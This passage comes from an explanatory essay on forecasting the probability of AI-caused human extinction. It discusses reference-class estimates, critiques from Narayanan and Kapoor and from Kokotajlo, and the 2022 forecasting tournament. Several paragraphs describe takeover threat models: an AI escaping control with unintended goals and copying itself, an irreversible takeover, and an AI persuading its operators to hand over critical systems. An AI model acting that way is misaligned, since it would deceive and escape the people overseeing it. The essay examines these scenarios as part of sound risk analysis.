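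| Products with serious defects | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The choice of average changes the overall answer by a factor of more than 100. Freitas-Groff says the work is rough, and in a later part of the same document the two means for species are 8.2% and 0.9%.

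The arithmetic mean is the better choice here. Each estimate assumes a different answer to which class AI belongs to, and a forecaster should weight it by the chance that its answer is right, as in the mixture formula for new strategies. The geometric mean is better suited to pooling several people's guesses at one number, which is what Jaime Sevilla recommended it for. But the arithmetic mean depends heavily on the weight given to the highest figures. A forecaster who puts 10% on the 67% estimate gets a risk of at least 6.7%, whatever the other estimates are. Freitas-Groff set his weights by intuition and invites readers to change them.

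His figures for the share of resources that AI might come to control were higher, averaging roughly 16 to 26%. This is partly because he counted governments and companies, which already control a large part of the economy, as examples of organisations more capable than any individual. A forecast of "catastrophe" therefore depends on whether the word includes humanity losing control without dying out.

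### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act at all on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. A state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A probability can help justify such a restriction if it comes from past cases, a sound theory or a forecaster with a proven record. They think these estimates have none of those sources.

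They accept that choosing any reference class takes judgement, but think the amount of judgement matters. An insurer who picks a different set of drivers might change an estimate of accident risk by 20%. For AI, they argue, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can be used to estimate asteroid risk because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to extinction.

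Freitas-Groff offers a partial answer based on animal species. The usual argument for AI risk is that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. If that is true of intelligence in general, it should also be true of animals, so the record of species is evidence about the argument even though it cannot supply a reliable rate. The evidence is weak because evolution shaped every animal, while companies train AI systems in quite different ways.

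The objection is hardest to answer on track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to favour the better forecaster with 95% confidence. If they answered the same questions, as in a tournament, luck would affect their scores almost equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will ever make, so a good record on elections is little help in judging who is right about tiny risks.

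Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. That is not quite right, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. This is near the top of the range because the arithmetic average of two such different numbers is about half the larger one.

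Their case against treating the estimates as measurements is convincing, but it doesn't show that governments can do without any estimate. An official deciding whether to restrict open models acts on some view of how likely a disaster is, and that view is harder to criticise if the number is left unstated.

### Reference class tennis

Kokotajlo is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he also thinks people claim too much for these methods. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, trusting experts, correcting for bias by intuition and dismissing a claim because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Experiments had shown that reference class forecasting works, and people were giving the same trust to methods that nobody had tested in the same way.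 He recommended dropping the term and naming the method.

The post opens with someone's remark that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo replied that this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk since the 2000s, went further in the comments. He wrote that in the successful experiments, the new case was always the same kind of case as the old ones, as when people use previous years to predict how late they will finish their Christmas shopping. If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, he would call the comparison an analogy. By this test, species are only an analogy for AI, because a computer program differs from any mammal more than mammals differ from each other. Inventions come closer to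 being a true reference class for AI, but only because they vary so much, which also makes their average less informative.

Two people who disagree about AI can each keep proposing reference classes that favour their own side, which Kokotajlo and others call reference class tennis. One says AI is like electricity, the other says it is like the arrival of humans, and neither has a rule for deciding which class to use.

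A commenter noted that the same objection applies to ordinary forecasting tournaments. Any political event belongs to many classes, and forecasters choose among them by judgement, yet good forecasters still succeed. Freedom to choose the class therefore doesn't by itself prevent good forecasts, but the commenter conceded that the problem might be much larger elsewhere. It probably is for AI catastrophe, because tournament questions are usually settled within a year or so, and forecasters can learn from the results which kinds of class work. Another commenter thought that even Yudkowsky's "same bag" is a judgement, since nobody knows that this year will resemble the last ten.

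Later reviewers defended the term "outside view". One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the sensible response is to ask what someone means by the term. Another found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about how something works, without assuming that either kind is better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

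Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not damning, because comparing classes at least shows which one a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his results, only the class of displaced species and the loosest definition of a product defect include estimates above 50%. Someone who believes extinction is more likely than not must therefore either compare AI with humans in particular or rely on something other than base rates.

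### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor give these results:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups had months to argue and could earn money by persuading each other, but few people changed their minds. Their written reasons included little that could have settled the disagreement. Some forecasters imagined an AI system that talks its operators into handing over critical systems, and others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

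A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* similarly notes that contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to those who hold them. People's worldviews also affect which reference class seems natural to them, so comparing more classes is unlikely to bring the two groups into agreement.

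Since the tournament, AI has progressed much faster than the superforecasters expected, and somewhat faster than the experts did. That is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, but probably not by a factor of eight. Suppose one of them reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it did. Becoming certain that such AI would exist would raise the estimate only to 0.76%. The rest of the gap is about what powerful AI would do, which the forecasts of benchmark scores don't test.

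The people who answered may also have been unrepresentative. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers and forecasters both lean towards high estimates, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

### Why new strategies matter more here

Reasoning models disrupted forecasts of AI progress, but forecasters could adjust within a year or two because the companies still wanted higher benchmark scores and each new model provided fresh data. Forecasters of a catastrophe might face actors whose goals have changed, and they might not get fresh data to adjust with.

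One reason is that the actor may be new. A forecaster can often guess from a government's or terrorist group's goals what it will try. But an AI system that escaped control might have goals its developers never intended, and there would be no record of earlier actors like it. It could also do things no conqueror could, such as copying itself. Nearly all of the mixture formula's forecast would then come from the two guesses about new strategies.

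A takeover might also be irreversible. Robust forecasting devices recover only after one large error, which is too late if the first successful takeover is final. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, at least one in 69 is more likely than not to succeed, and defenders would see only failures until then. They could learn from those failures, as airports learned from hijackings, but only if the attempts were visible and the attacker kept to methods they could recognise.

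People can study successful hijackings and the extinction of other species, but nobody would be left to study a human extinction. Suppose half of all possible worlds face a 1% risk of human extinction from each dangerous invention and the other half face a 20% risk. After nine inventions, 91% of the safer worlds survive and 13% of the more dangerous ones do. Someone who reasons that most survivors live in safer worlds would conclude that they have an 87% chance of living in one, and would put the risk from the next invention at 3.4%. But someone who reasons that survivors in either kind of world see no past extinction would learn nothing from its absence and put the risk at 10.5%. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct.

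Freitas-Groff expects this effect to matter mainly for natural risks, which have had hundreds of thousands of years to remove unlucky worlds. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If they carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, 92% of worlds would have survived them, so the missing worlds would barely distort the record. But if the risk were 3% a year, only 9% would have survived, and the survivors would still see a record with no extinction.
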